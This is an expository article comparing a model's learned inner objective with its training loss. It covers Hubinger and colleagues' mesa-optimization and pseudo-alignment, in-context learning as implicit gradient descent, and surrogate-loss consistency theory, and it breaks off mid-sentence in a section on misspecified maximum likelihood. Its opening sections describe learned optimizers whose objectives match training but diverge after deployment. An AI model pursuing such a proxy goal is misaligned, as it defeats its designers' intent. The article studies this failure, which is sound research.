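# When a learned surrogate objective matches the outer training objective and when it diverges

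## Two objectives: the loss used in training and the one the model minimizes inside

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce the outer loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are on the training data. The weights usually stay fixed after training, but some trained models still do a kind of fitting each time they process an input. Given a list of examples followed by a question, such a model builds a small predictor from the examples and uses it to answer the question. Building that predictor can amount to minimizing a second loss that nobody wrote down. This second loss, called the inner objective, is what the trained model's computation minimizes, or acts as if it minimizes, on the data in its input.

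Statisticians often minimize a convenient quantity, the surrogate, in the hope of also minimizing a different one, the target, and they have worked out when this succeeds. We can likewise ask when a trained model that minimizes its inner objective also makes the outer loss small, and what changes in the data would stop this from working.

What the designer wants can differ from both objectives. Suppose a transit agency wants passengers to stop missing buses, and its engineers train a model to predict how late the next bus will be, with squared error as the outer loss. Squared error only roughly matches the agency's goal, because it penalizes overestimating and underestimating the delay by two minutes equally, although the first makes people miss the bus and the second only makes them wait. The trained model might internally minimize something else, such as the total absolute distance to the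 recent delays in its input, which would make its prediction their median.

### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the terms that later work adopted for these two objectives in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, although the person who designed it was. In machine learning the base optimizer is normally gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A model produced by gradient descent that is itself an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" means below, the opposite of "meta"). The base objective is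 the criterion the base optimizer uses to select models, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the mesa-optimizer uses to select outputs. Objectives in the paper are maximized, so the base objective is the outer loss with its sign flipped.

Outer and inner alignment are separate problems. Outer alignment means making the base objective (here, squared error) match the designers' goal of fewer missed buses. Inner alignment means making the mesa-objective (here, absolute error) match the base objective.

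"Inner objective" is a broader term than "mesa-objective" because it also covers models that merely act as if they minimize something. Hubinger and colleagues call this as-if objective the behavioral objective, which is roughly the reward function an ideal observer would infer from the system's behavior. Any system, even a bottle cap, perfectly maximizes the objective "do whatever this system does", so an as-if objective is useful only when it is simple and predicts what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried yet. Researchers dispute whether particular models have an inner objective in the strict sense, both for attention layers and for agents trained by reward.

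Why would training leave a gap between the two objectives? Because it scores outputs. If the mesa-optimizer computes the best policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing outputs) by its own lights, the relationship between the levels is

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right],$$

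where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The mesa-objective appears only in the second expression. It affects the first only through the policy it yields, so two mesa-objectives that yield the same policy on the training data get the same score.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a button and a lamp. Pressing the button is the only way to turn on the lamp, which lights ten seconds later, and training rewards lamplight. An agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes light will both press as often as they can. The ten-second delay before each reward reveals that the reward comes from the lamp, so the environment contains the information needed to tell the objectives apart. But training doesn't use that information to select between the two agents, because they behave identically. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the same point, stating that the model's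 objective and the training cost "only have to agree on the training data".

Training does put some pressure on a model's internals. Penalties on large weights act on them directly, and neural networks tend toward simple functions even without a penalty. But these pressures are coarse and can favor the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that they often will, partly because a training set is usually compatible with many wrong objectives and few right ones, and partly because a good proxy saves computation. A model that pursues the proxy directly need not work out, every time it runs, how its actions bear on the base objective. The first reason is weaker than it looks, since gradient descent does not pick objectives at random. The second at least identifies a property, lower computation, that training could favor.

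That leaves the matter of why a model would optimize anything internally, when training could simply install good habits. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let the base optimizer have $P$ bits of optimization to spend across $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and let $f(x)$ be the cost of finding a model that can do $x$ bits of optimization for itself. Each situation then gets

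$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second does not, so it becomes better to find a model that does its own optimization as it runs. They concede that the assumptions are questionable. Still, the argument fits fairly well for a model that meets a new task in every input.

### Fitting a small model to the prompt

That setting is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and tested it by placing typically 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. They described training as an outer loop and in-context learning as an inner loop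 within the forward pass (one run of the computation from input to output). They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from training, and only learning a new task would require fitting.

Attention lets a model with fixed weights fit data. GPT-3 is a transformer, a network that represents its input as a sequence of vectors, one per token (a word, a piece of a word or, in the experiments below, a data point). An attention layer multiplies each vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it may attend to, uses a softmax to turn these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights. Linear attention skips the softmax and uses the raw dot products as weights.

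von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single layer of linear attention can carry out one step of gradient descent on a loss built from the prompt. The simplest version takes a few lines. The prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x$. Take a linear predictor $y = Wx$ and its squared error on the pairs,

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2 .$$

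Start from $W = 0$ and take one gradient step of size $\eta$. The result is $W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, and its prediction for the new input is

$$W x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i^\top x).$$

This is a sum of the $y_i$, each weighted by the dot product of $x_i$ with $x$. Linear attention computes exactly this when the values are the $y_i$, the keys are the $x_i$ and the query is $x$. The matrix $W$ exists only implicitly, during one forward pass, and is not one of the network's weights. The step size $\eta$ is part of those weights, so training can tune it.

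A construction like this proves that a layer could work this way, but experiments on trained models are needed to find out whether one does. von Oswald and colleagues ran such experiments on small regression problems and found a close match, but they expect linear attention to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result. In a transformer block, an attention layer feeds a small ordinary network called an MLP. The paper shows that running the block with a context gives the same output as running it without the context after a low-rank change to the MLP's weights. In this sense, a prompt acts like a weight update, but the equivalence alone does not establish which objective, if any, the update reduces.

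### The nested problem

With $C$ for the examples in the context and $\varphi$ for the parameters of the small implicit model, the two levels are

$$\hat\varphi(C,\theta) = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; L_{\text{in}}(\varphi;\, C, \theta),$$

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{C,x,y}\left[\,\ell_{\text{out}}\big(g_{\hat\varphi(C,\theta)}(x),\, y\big)\right].$$

The inner problem is to choose $\varphi$ from the context. The outer problem is to choose the weights $\theta$ so that the predictions $g_{\hat\varphi}(x)$ have low average loss over the training contexts. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) defines the outer problem as minimizing an expected loss over prompts, each generated from a newly drawn function. It notes that this problem is unusual because its solution is itself a learning algorithm.

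Ridge regression makes a good concrete inner problem, and Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that transformers can implement it. The inner objective is the squared error on the context plus a penalty on large parameters,

$$L_{\text{in}}(\varphi) = \sum_i (\varphi^\top x_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert\varphi\rVert^2, \qquad \hat\varphi = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

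with the context inputs as the rows of $X$. Here $\lambda$ belongs to $\theta$. Training sets it to whatever value gave the best predictions on the training tasks, and the model carries that value along to every later prompt, suitable or not. In practice a model may also stop well short of the inner minimum, as the single gradient step above does. Then $\hat\varphi$ is only a partly optimized answer, and an error can come from the unfinished optimization as well as from the choice of objective.

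There can be more than two levels of optimization. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model and its training procedure as a set of nested or parallel optimization problems, each with its own stream of data, and treats in-context learning as a consequence of having more than one level. Two levels are enough to ask whether one objective is a good surrogate for another.

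### What it means for two objectives to match

Let $P$ be the distribution that the data come from. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss under $P$. A population minimizer is a predictor with the lowest risk, which may not be the one that does best on a finite sample. The excess risk of a predictor is its risk minus the lowest achievable risk. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) distinguishes the lowest risk achievable by any function from the lowest achievable within the class of functions that the learner can represent. If that class is poor, even its best predictor can have a large excess risk relative to the best of all functions.

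A surrogate is consistent if every sequence of predictors that minimizes its risk also minimizes the target's risk (Frank, 2025, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*). The converse is not required. An objective that gives every predictor the same score shares a minimizer with any target, but it is useless as a surrogate because every predictor minimizes it. For a classifier, the surrogate is the loss used in training and the target is the error rate. For a model that learns in context, the surrogate is the inner objective and the target is the outer loss.

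"The objectives match" can mean at least three things. The strongest claim about a single distribution is that both objectives rank all candidate solutions in the same order. A weaker claim is that they share a minimizer on the training distribution, even if they rank the other candidates differently. The claim that matters after deployment is that they also share a minimizer on shifted distributions. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation from input to output stays the same. In a task shift, the new data follow different input-output relations.

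Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways that reward functions can match. Rewards that order all policies alike have the same optimal policies, but rewards with the same optimal policies may order the other policies differently. They also explain why the numerical distance between two rewards is a poor guide to whether they rank policies alike. Multiplying a reward by a million changes its values greatly but leaves the ranking intact. A tiny reward and its negative are numerically close, yet they rank policies in opposite order.

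The bus example, with invented numbers, shows how the second and third kinds of match can differ. Each route has its own typical delay of $m$ minutes, which the model has to work out from a long list of past delays in the prompt. On every training route the delay is $m-2$ with probability 0.2, $m$ with probability 0.4 and $m+1$ with probability 0.4. The inner objective is absolute error, so $\hat\varphi$ settles at the median, $m$. The outer loss is squared error, for which the best prediction is the mean, which is also $m$. The objectives therefore share a minimizer on every training route, and the excess risk is essentially zero. But they rank other predictions differently. Absolute error is lower at $m+1$ than at $m-0.5$ (excess 0.2 against 0.3), while squared error is lower at $m-0.5$ (excess 0.25 against 1).

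Then roadworks begin, and the delays of $m+1$ become delays of $m+10$. This task shift leaves the median at $m$ but raises the mean to $m+3.6$. The model still predicts $m$, which gives an expected squared error of 40.8. Predicting the mean would give 27.84, so the model's excess risk is $3.6^2 = 12.96$. A longer prompt would not help, because $m$ already minimizes the model's inner objective. Given long prompts, a second model that minimized squared error inside would have had almost the same outer loss throughout training, and it would have no excess risk now.

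Two objectives that agree perfectly on the training distribution may still diverge when the distribution shifts. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it earns a reward for reaching a door. As long as doors are the only red things in the mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" give every policy the same score. If the doors are instead blue and the mazes contain other objects that are red, which is a covariate shift, an agent that pursues red things will walk past the doors even though it can still navigate well. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not robustly on future data, and robustly aligned if the agreement holds across distributions.

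## Case 1: a convex loss standing in for classification error

For a classifier, the target is the error rate, the share of inputs it mislabels. The surrogate is a smoother training loss, such as the hinge or logistic loss. Both have known formulas, unlike the inner objective of a trained network, so statisticians have worked out in detail when minimizing the surrogate also minimizes the error rate.

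The two labels are $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The classifier computes a score $f(x)$ and predicts its sign. The product $yf(x)$, called the margin, is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows as the score moves further from zero on the correct side. The error rate is the average of a loss that equals 1 for inputs with a negative margin and 0 for the rest. (A score of exactly zero counts as an error below, except where noted.) A surrogate uses the loss $\phi(yf(x))$ instead, where $\phi$ falls gradually as the margin rises. The hinge loss is $\phi(\alpha)=\max(0,1-\alpha)$ and the logistic loss is $\phi(\alpha)=\log(1+e^{-\alpha})$.

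The error rate is hard to minimize directly. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no predictions, so the error rate is flat almost everywhere and its gradient gives no direction to move in. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) point out in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that even among linear classifiers, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general. A convex surrogate avoids both problems. If the score is linear in the weights, the surrogate risk is convex in them, and standard methods find its minimum quickly.

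### Getting the sign right at each input

Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ has the label $+1$. No classifier has a lower error rate than the one that predicts $+1$ where $\eta(x)>1/2$ and $-1$ where $\eta(x)<1/2$. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out which surrogates lead to this classifier. They start with a single input. If its score is $\alpha$, its expected surrogate loss is

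$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha).$$

"Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds" calls a loss $\phi$ classification-calibrated if, whenever the probability $\eta$ of the positive class is not $1/2$, the lowest attainable expected loss is strictly higher when the score $\alpha$ must be zero or have the wrong sign. The paper proves that a convex $\phi$ has this property exactly when it is differentiable at zero and $\phi'(0)<0$.

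The condition is sufficient because the slope of $C_\eta$ at $\alpha=0$ is $(2\eta-1)\,\phi'(0)$. When $\eta>1/2$, this slope is negative, so raising the score slightly above zero lowers the loss, and by convexity no score at or below zero can give as low a loss. When $\eta<1/2$, the slope is positive, and the same argument shows that the best score is negative. The shape of $\phi$ away from zero affects the size of the best score but not its sign.

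A kink at zero stops a convex loss from reliably identifying the more likely label. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to $e^{-2\alpha}$ for $\alpha\le 0$ and $e^{-\alpha}$ for $\alpha>0$, which is convex and decreasing but has a slope of $-2$ just left of zero and $-1$ just right of it. If the positive label has probability $\eta=0.4$, moving the score up or down from zero raises the expected loss, so the best score is zero. The best score is also zero for $\eta=0.6$, so it doesn't show which label is more likely.

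The surrogate risk of $f$ is the average of $C_{\eta(x)}(f(x))$ over all inputs. A learner that can use any function can set the score at each input separately, so it minimizes the average by minimizing every term. This gets every sign right, regardless of how common each input is. With an unrestricted class, a covariate shift therefore does not harm the match between surrogate and target, provided the training data covered the inputs that the shift makes more common.

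### How much error a given surrogate risk allows

In practice nobody reaches the exact minimum, so it matters how quickly the error rate improves as the surrogate risk falls. Write $R$ for the error rate, $R_\phi$ for the surrogate risk, and a star for the lowest value that any function achieves. Bartlett and colleagues proved that

$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big) \;\le\; R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*$$

for every $f$ and every distribution. For a convex calibrated loss,

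$$\psi(\theta) = \phi(0) - \min_\alpha C_{(1+\theta)/2}(\alpha),$$

or the infimum, if no score attains the minimum. This is the extra surrogate loss from giving a score of zero to an input whose probability of being $+1$ is $(1+\theta)/2$.

The proof again goes input by input. Where $f$ has the wrong sign, it errs with probability $\max(\eta,1-\eta)$ instead of the minimum possible $\min(\eta,1-\eta)$, so the input contributes $|2\eta-1|$ to the excess error. The same input contributes at least $\psi(|2\eta-1|)$ to the excess surrogate risk, because a score of the wrong sign is never better than a score of zero. Since $\psi$ is convex and $\psi(0)=0$, Jensen's inequality extends the bound to averages over inputs. No better bound of this form exists, because for each $\theta$ there are distributions and classifiers that come arbitrarily close to equality.

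The table applies the formula to four losses. The last column gives the largest excess error compatible with an excess surrogate risk of 0.01.

| Loss | $\phi(\alpha)$ | $\psi(\theta)$ | Excess error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-\alpha)$ | $\theta$ | 1% |
| Squared hinge | $\max(0,1-\alpha)^2$ | $\theta^2$ | 10% |
| Exponential | $e^{-\alpha}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | about 14% |
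| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | $\tfrac12[(1+\theta)\log(1+\theta)+(1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)]$ | about 14% |

The gap between the hinge loss and the others extends beyond these examples. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) shows that for smooth convex losses with nonzero slope and curvature at zero, the bound on excess error always shrinks like the square root of the excess surrogate risk. For the hinge loss, it shrinks in proportion to the excess surrogate risk. These are worst-case rates, and they involve inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely. Bartlett and colleagues prove faster rates for data in which such inputs are rare.

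### Moving the inputs of a one-parameter classifier

Real classifiers cannot set each score separately, and a small invented example shows what happens as a result. The classifier is $\text{sign}(wx)$, with a single weight $w$. Nine tenths of the inputs are at $x=1$ and one tenth are at $x=-a$, where $a$ is positive, and every input has the label $+1$. Any positive $w$ misclassifies only the inputs at $-a$, for an error rate of 10%, while any negative $w$ misclassifies only those at $1$, for an error rate of 90%.

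The hinge risk is

$$0.9\max(0,\,1-w) + 0.1\max(0,\,1+aw).$$

Between $w=-1/a$ and $w=1$ this equals $1+(0.1a-0.9)\,w$, a straight line, and it rises as $w$ moves away from that interval in either direction, so the minimum is at an endpoint. If $a<9$, the line slopes down and the minimizer is $w=1$. If $a>9$, it slopes up and the minimizer is $w=-1/a$.

| $a$ | Hinge minimizer | Its hinge risk | Its error rate | Best achievable with $\text{sign}(wx)$ |
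|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $w=1$ | 0.6 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | $w=1$ | 0.9 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | $w=-0.05$ | 0.945 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | $w=-0.01$ | 0.909 | 90% | 10% |

At $a=20$, $w=1$ gives a hinge loss of zero on nine tenths of the inputs and 21 on each of the others, for an average of 2.1. With $w=-0.05$, the loss is 1.05 on the nine tenths and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.945. The few distant inputs have a large effect on the average because the hinge loss grows with the size of a wrong score, and the score is proportional to $x$.

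The label is $+1$ everywhere, so the change from $a=5$ to $a=20$ is a pure covariate shift. It raises the hinge minimizer's excess error, relative to the best classifier of this form, from zero to 80 percentage points. A classifier trained at $a=5$ and then frozen keeps $w=1$ and still errs on only 10% of the inputs at $a=20$, but a learner that minimizes the hinge loss afresh on the new data switches to $w=-0.05$. The excess error therefore comes from minimizing the surrogate again on shifted data, which a model also does if it fits a predictor to each new prompt. Covariate shift can also change what a misspecified regression model converges to, which is part of the next case.

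Switching to the logistic, exponential or squared hinge loss would not help, because each fails at $a=9$, just as the hinge loss does. For any differentiable $\phi$, the slope of the surrogate risk at $w=0$ is $\phi'(0)\,\mathbb{E}[yx]$, and here $\mathbb{E}[yx]=0.9-0.1a$. If $\phi$ is also convex and calibrated, the minimizer has the same sign as $0.9-0.1a$, which changes sign at $a=9$.

All of this is consistent with the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues, which compares a classifier with the best of all functions. The constant score $f(x)=1$ has no errors and no hinge loss, so at $a=20$ the excess error is 0.9 and the excess hinge risk is 0.945. The inequality then reduces to $0.9 \le 0.945$, which is true but almost uninformative, because no choice of $w$ brings the hinge risk near zero.

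Vijaykumar and Reich (2022) describe the mismatch geometrically in *Classification as Direction Recovery*. Multiplying a linear classifier's weights by a positive number changes no predictions, so the error rate depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while the surrogate risk also depends on its length. In one dimension the direction is the sign of $w$, and at $a=20$ minimizing the hinge loss favors smaller scores on the distant inputs over the right direction.

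### Worst cases and margins

Ben-David and colleagues proved that this can happen with every convex loss. In their construction, a small fraction $\nu$ of the data is far from zero and has the wrong labels, with half at $x=-1$ labeled $+1$ and half at $x=1$ labeled $-1$. The rest is close to zero and has the right labels, with half at $x=M$ labeled $+1$ and half at $x=-M$ labeled $-1$. Predicting the sign of $x$ gives an error rate of $\nu$. But when $M$ is small enough, minimizing any calibrated convex loss gives the opposite classifier, with an error rate of $1-\nu$. Since $\nu$ can be arbitrarily small, the surrogate can select a classifier that is wrong on almost all the data even when some linear classifier is nearly perfect.

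This is the $\text{sign}(wx)$ example in another form. Multiplying each input by its label and dividing by $M$ puts a fraction $1-\nu$ of the data at $1$ and a fraction $\nu$ at $-1/M$. But adding a constant to the score would fix the $\text{sign}(wx)$ example, because all its labels are the same, whereas it doesn't help with Ben-David and colleagues' data, because those data are symmetric.

The hinge minimizer's error rate can be bounded if the inputs that a good classifier gets right are guaranteed to lie some distance from its boundary. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1, and some weight vector of length at most $B$ gives a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction $\nu$ of the data. The inputs with that margin lie at least $1/B$ from the boundary. Ben-David and colleagues show that the hinge minimizer then has an error rate of at most $(B+1)\nu$. The weight vector has no hinge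 loss on the inputs with a margin of at least 1 and a loss of at most $B+1$ on each of the others, because its scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. Its hinge risk is therefore at most $(B+1)\nu$. The hinge minimizer's risk is no higher, and its error rate cannot exceed its hinge risk.

Once $\nu$ reaches $1/(B+1)$, the bound is 100% and therefore uninformative, and the construction above shows that no better bound is possible there. With $\nu=0.1$ this happens at $B=9$. In the invented example, shrinking the inputs to length at most 1 puts the majority at $1/a$, so $B=a$ and the bound reaches 100% exactly where the hinge minimizer changes sign. Below that point the bound can be very loose. At $a=5$ it allows an error rate of 60%, while the actual rate is 10%.

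Ben-David and colleagues prove that every convex loss has a worst-case error of at least the smaller of $(B+1)\nu/2$ and one half, so the hinge loss is within a factor of two of the best possible guarantee for a convex loss. The logistic loss behaves similarly to the hinge loss for large $B$. The worst-case error grows quadratically in $B$ for the squared hinge loss and exponentially for the exponential loss, because both penalize a few distant mistakes much more heavily.

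### Constraints on the predictions and constraints on the scores

A lender or hospital may allow only classifiers that are simple, fair by some measure, or monotone, meaning that a higher value of some input can never turn a yes into a no. This restriction can exclude the best classifier overall. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2026), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, study what a surrogate achieves in such cases, where the realistic target is the best classifier that satisfies the constraint.

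Whether minimizing a surrogate loss still gives the best permitted classifier under a constraint depends on what the constraint restricts. If it limits only which inputs may receive a positive prediction, and leaves the size of the scores free, the hinge loss is the only commonly used surrogate for which this always holds. Moving one input from the negative to the positive side changes the expected error by $1-2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the probability that its label is positive. With the best score on each side, the expected hinge loss changes by the same amount. The expected squared loss $(1-\alpha)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the margin, changes in the same direction but by $(1-2\eta)^2$ in size. Without a constraint, all calibrated losses give the best classifier because only the sign of the change matters. A constraint forces trade-offs between inputs, so the size of each change matters too.

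An invented hiring rule makes the trade-off concrete. The employer wants to accept people who will stay for a year, and the rule must be monotone in a test score. Low scorers are 80% of applicants, and 70% of them stay. High scorers are the other 20%, and all of them soon leave for better jobs. The ideal rule would accept only low scorers, which monotonicity forbids. Accepting everyone has an error rate of 44% and rejecting everyone 56%. The hinge risk ranks these two correctly, at 0.68 and 0.80. The squared loss gives 0.872 for accepting everyone and 0.80 for rejecting everyone, so minimizing it leads to the worse rule. (Kitagawa and colleagues treat a score of zero as a positive prediction, and these figures do the same.)

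This argument for the hinge loss has a practical problem. The set of all score functions that satisfy such a constraint is usually not convex, which removes the computational reason for using a surrogate. Restoring convexity requires restricting the scores themselves, for example to linear functions, and Kitagawa and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail even for the hinge loss. The $\text{sign}(wx)$ example fails in this way. If the scores at $1$ and $-a$ only had to have opposite signs, one could score the inputs at $1$ as $+1$ and those at $-a$ as barely negative, for a hinge risk of about 0.1. The reverse assignment would give about 0.9, so the right classifier would have the lower hinge risk for every $a$. The failure comes from the linear form, which ties the size of each score to the input's distance from zero.

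Some restrictions on the classifier are safe if the hinge risk is minimized exactly. For monotone rules, we can search over only monotone score functions, which form a convex set, and the exact hinge minimizer is also the best monotone classifier. A near-minimizer can be much worse. Kitagawa and colleagues give an example with two equally common inputs, the lower one always labelled $+1$ and the higher one always $-1$, where scores may not decrease from the lower to the higher. Giving both inputs the same score has a hinge risk of 1 and an error rate of 50%, the best possible. Scores of $-0.001$ and $+0.001$ have a hinge risk of 1.001 and an error rate of 100%. Real training always stops a little short of the minimum, so the guarantee for the exact minimizer doesn't cover the classifier that training produces.

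### A class that contains the best classifier

These failures can occur even when the class contains the best classifier. Cheng and Duchi (2026) prove this for linear scores in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*. For any margin-based convex surrogate, they construct a distribution on which some linear classifier is the best of all functions, meaning that the sign of $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle$ matches the more likely label at every input. The surrogate's minimizer still has a higher error rate than $\theta^*$ and points in a direction almost perpendicular to it.

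This happens because a linear class can contain a function with the right signs but none with the right scores. The following example uses three equally common inputs in the plane and the squared loss, for which the ideal score at each input is $2\eta-1$.

| Input | $\eta$ | Ideal score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,1)$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| $(1,\,-1)$ | 0.7 | 0.4 | $-0.27$ |
| $(10,\,0)$ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

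The label $+1$ is more likely for all three inputs, so the weights $(1,0)$ give the best possible classifier, with an error rate of 23%. The least-squares weights are $(1/30,\,0.3)$, about 84 degrees away. They misclassify the second input, which raises the error rate to 37%. The third input is far from the origin but has an uncertain label, so the fit keeps the score there low by shrinking the first weight, which the classifier needs, almost to zero.

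The effect of such an angle on classification error depends on where the inputs lie. Vijaykumar and Reich show that if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, two linear classifiers at an angle $\theta$ disagree on a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of them, so a classifier perpendicular to the best one would disagree with it on half the inputs.

Cheng and Duchi also propose a remedy that changes the labels and keeps the loss. Several people label each input independently, and the learner trains on the majority vote. As the number of votes grows, the label at each input becomes nearly certain. They prove that the error rate then converges to the best possible for surrogates, such as the logistic loss, that approach zero on confidently correct scores. In the illustration, perfect majority votes would make every label $+1$, and least squares would give the weights $(2/17,\,0)$, which classify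 all three inputs correctly. The theorem still requires the class to contain the best classifier, and it applies in the limit of infinitely many votes. It does not help with $\text{sign}(wx)$, because the labels there have no noise to remove.

It is less clear how often ordinary data cause this kind of trouble. Cheng, Duchi and a coauthor found earlier that, with two classes and inputs from a standard normal distribution, logistic regression recovers the right direction even if the assumed relation between score and probability is wrong. This guarantee fails with three or more classes. Cheng and Duchi show that, under a technical condition, an error in the assumed relation on an arbitrarily small set of scores can turn the fitted weights away from the right direction.

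### Bounds for a particular class

A learner with a restricted class $\mathcal{H}$ wants to know how its classifier compares with the best one in $\mathcal{H}$. $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds address this directly. As Mao and colleagues define them, they have the form

$$R(h)-R^*(\mathcal{H})+M(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_\phi(h)-R_\phi^*(\mathcal{H})+M_\phi(\mathcal{H})\big)$$

for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ and every distribution. $R^*(\mathcal{H})$ and $R_\phi^*(\mathcal{H})$ are the lowest error rate and surrogate risk within the class, and $\Gamma$ is a nondecreasing concave function. The two remaining terms are minimizability gaps. For the surrogate,

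$$M_\phi(\mathcal{H}) = \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\mathbb{E}_x\big[C_\phi(h,x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}C_\phi(h,x)\Big],$$

where $C_\phi(h,x)$ is the expected surrogate loss of $h$ at $x$. $M(\mathcal{H})$ is the same quantity for the error rate. The gap compares the best that a single member of the class can do on all inputs with what one could do by picking a different member for each input. It is the price of having to compromise.

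In the $\text{sign}(wx)$ example with $a=20$, the weight $w=1$ has no hinge loss at $x=1$ and $w=-0.05$ has none at $x=-20$. Choosing $w$ separately for each input would therefore give zero hinge risk, so the hinge gap equals the minimum hinge risk, 0.945. The gap for the error rate is 0.1. For the hinge loss and this class $\Gamma(t)=t$, so the bound for the hinge minimizer is $R(h)-0.1+0.1\le 0.945$. This permits an excess error of up to 0.845 over the best $w$, and the actual excess is 0.8. The inequality for unrestricted functions gave the same bound, because a suitable $w$ can produce any score at any single input. $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds can improve on that inequality when the class also limits the scores available at each input, for instance by capping the size of the weights.

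*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025), a doctoral thesis, gives the most complete account of $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds. It argues that ordinary consistency, which concerns all measurable functions, is not relevant to a learner that uses a smaller class. Consistency also describes only a limit, whereas an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound applies to any member of the class, including one that training has only partly optimized. The thesis derives explicit bounds for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer, and extends them to multiclass classification and to the cross-entropy loss common in deep learning. It also considers a target that counts a prediction as wrong whenever some small perturbation of the input would make it wrong. It finds that, under mild assumptions, the natural convex surrogates for this target, which take the worst loss over all the perturbations,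 have no nontrivial bound.

Mao and colleagues state that even where a bound exists, it does not guarantee that minimizing the surrogate will minimize the error rate within the class. As training drives the surrogate risk down to $R_\phi^*(\mathcal{H})$, the bound on the excess error falls only to $\Gamma(M_\phi(\mathcal{H}))-M(\mathcal{H})$. With the squared hinge loss and a class that can produce any score at each input, $\Gamma(t)=\sqrt t$, so when the surrogate gap $M_\phi(\mathcal{H})$ is 0.01, the bound allows an excess error of up to 10 percentage points minus the error-rate gap $M(\mathcal{H})$. The surrogate gap is also hard to compute in practice because it depends on $\eta(x)$, which the learner doesn't know.

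The gaps vanish if $\mathcal{H}$ contains all measurable functions, or if some member of the class fits the data perfectly. Mao and colleagues regard perfect fit as especially relevant to large neural networks. That is reasonable for the training distribution, but the gaps depend on the distribution as well as the class. If every input is at $x=1$ with a positive label, the classifier $\text{sign}(wx)$ with $w=1$ has zero hinge loss and makes no errors, so both gaps are zero. If a tenth of the inputs move to $x=-20$ and keep the same label, the hinge gap rises to 0.945.

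## Case 2: fitting the wrong model by least squares or maximum likelihood

In Case 1 the surrogate and the target were different losses. They can also diverge because the model is wrong, even when the loss is sensible. Statisticians often fit a distribution to data by maximum likelihood, which means choosing a family of distributions and picking the member that makes the observed data most probable. The surrogate is the average negative log-likelihood, and the target is whatever the statistician wanted to learn, such as a mean, the effect of a drug or the best prediction for new inputs. Least squares is the special case in which the family has normal noise of constant variance, because the logarithm of a normal density is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error.

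### The parameter that a wrong model converges to

Let $g$ be the density that the data come from, and let $f(x\mid\theta)$ be the family that the statistician fits. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives what happens when $g$ is not in the family. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood of each $\theta$ converges to its expectation under $g$, which splits into two terms:

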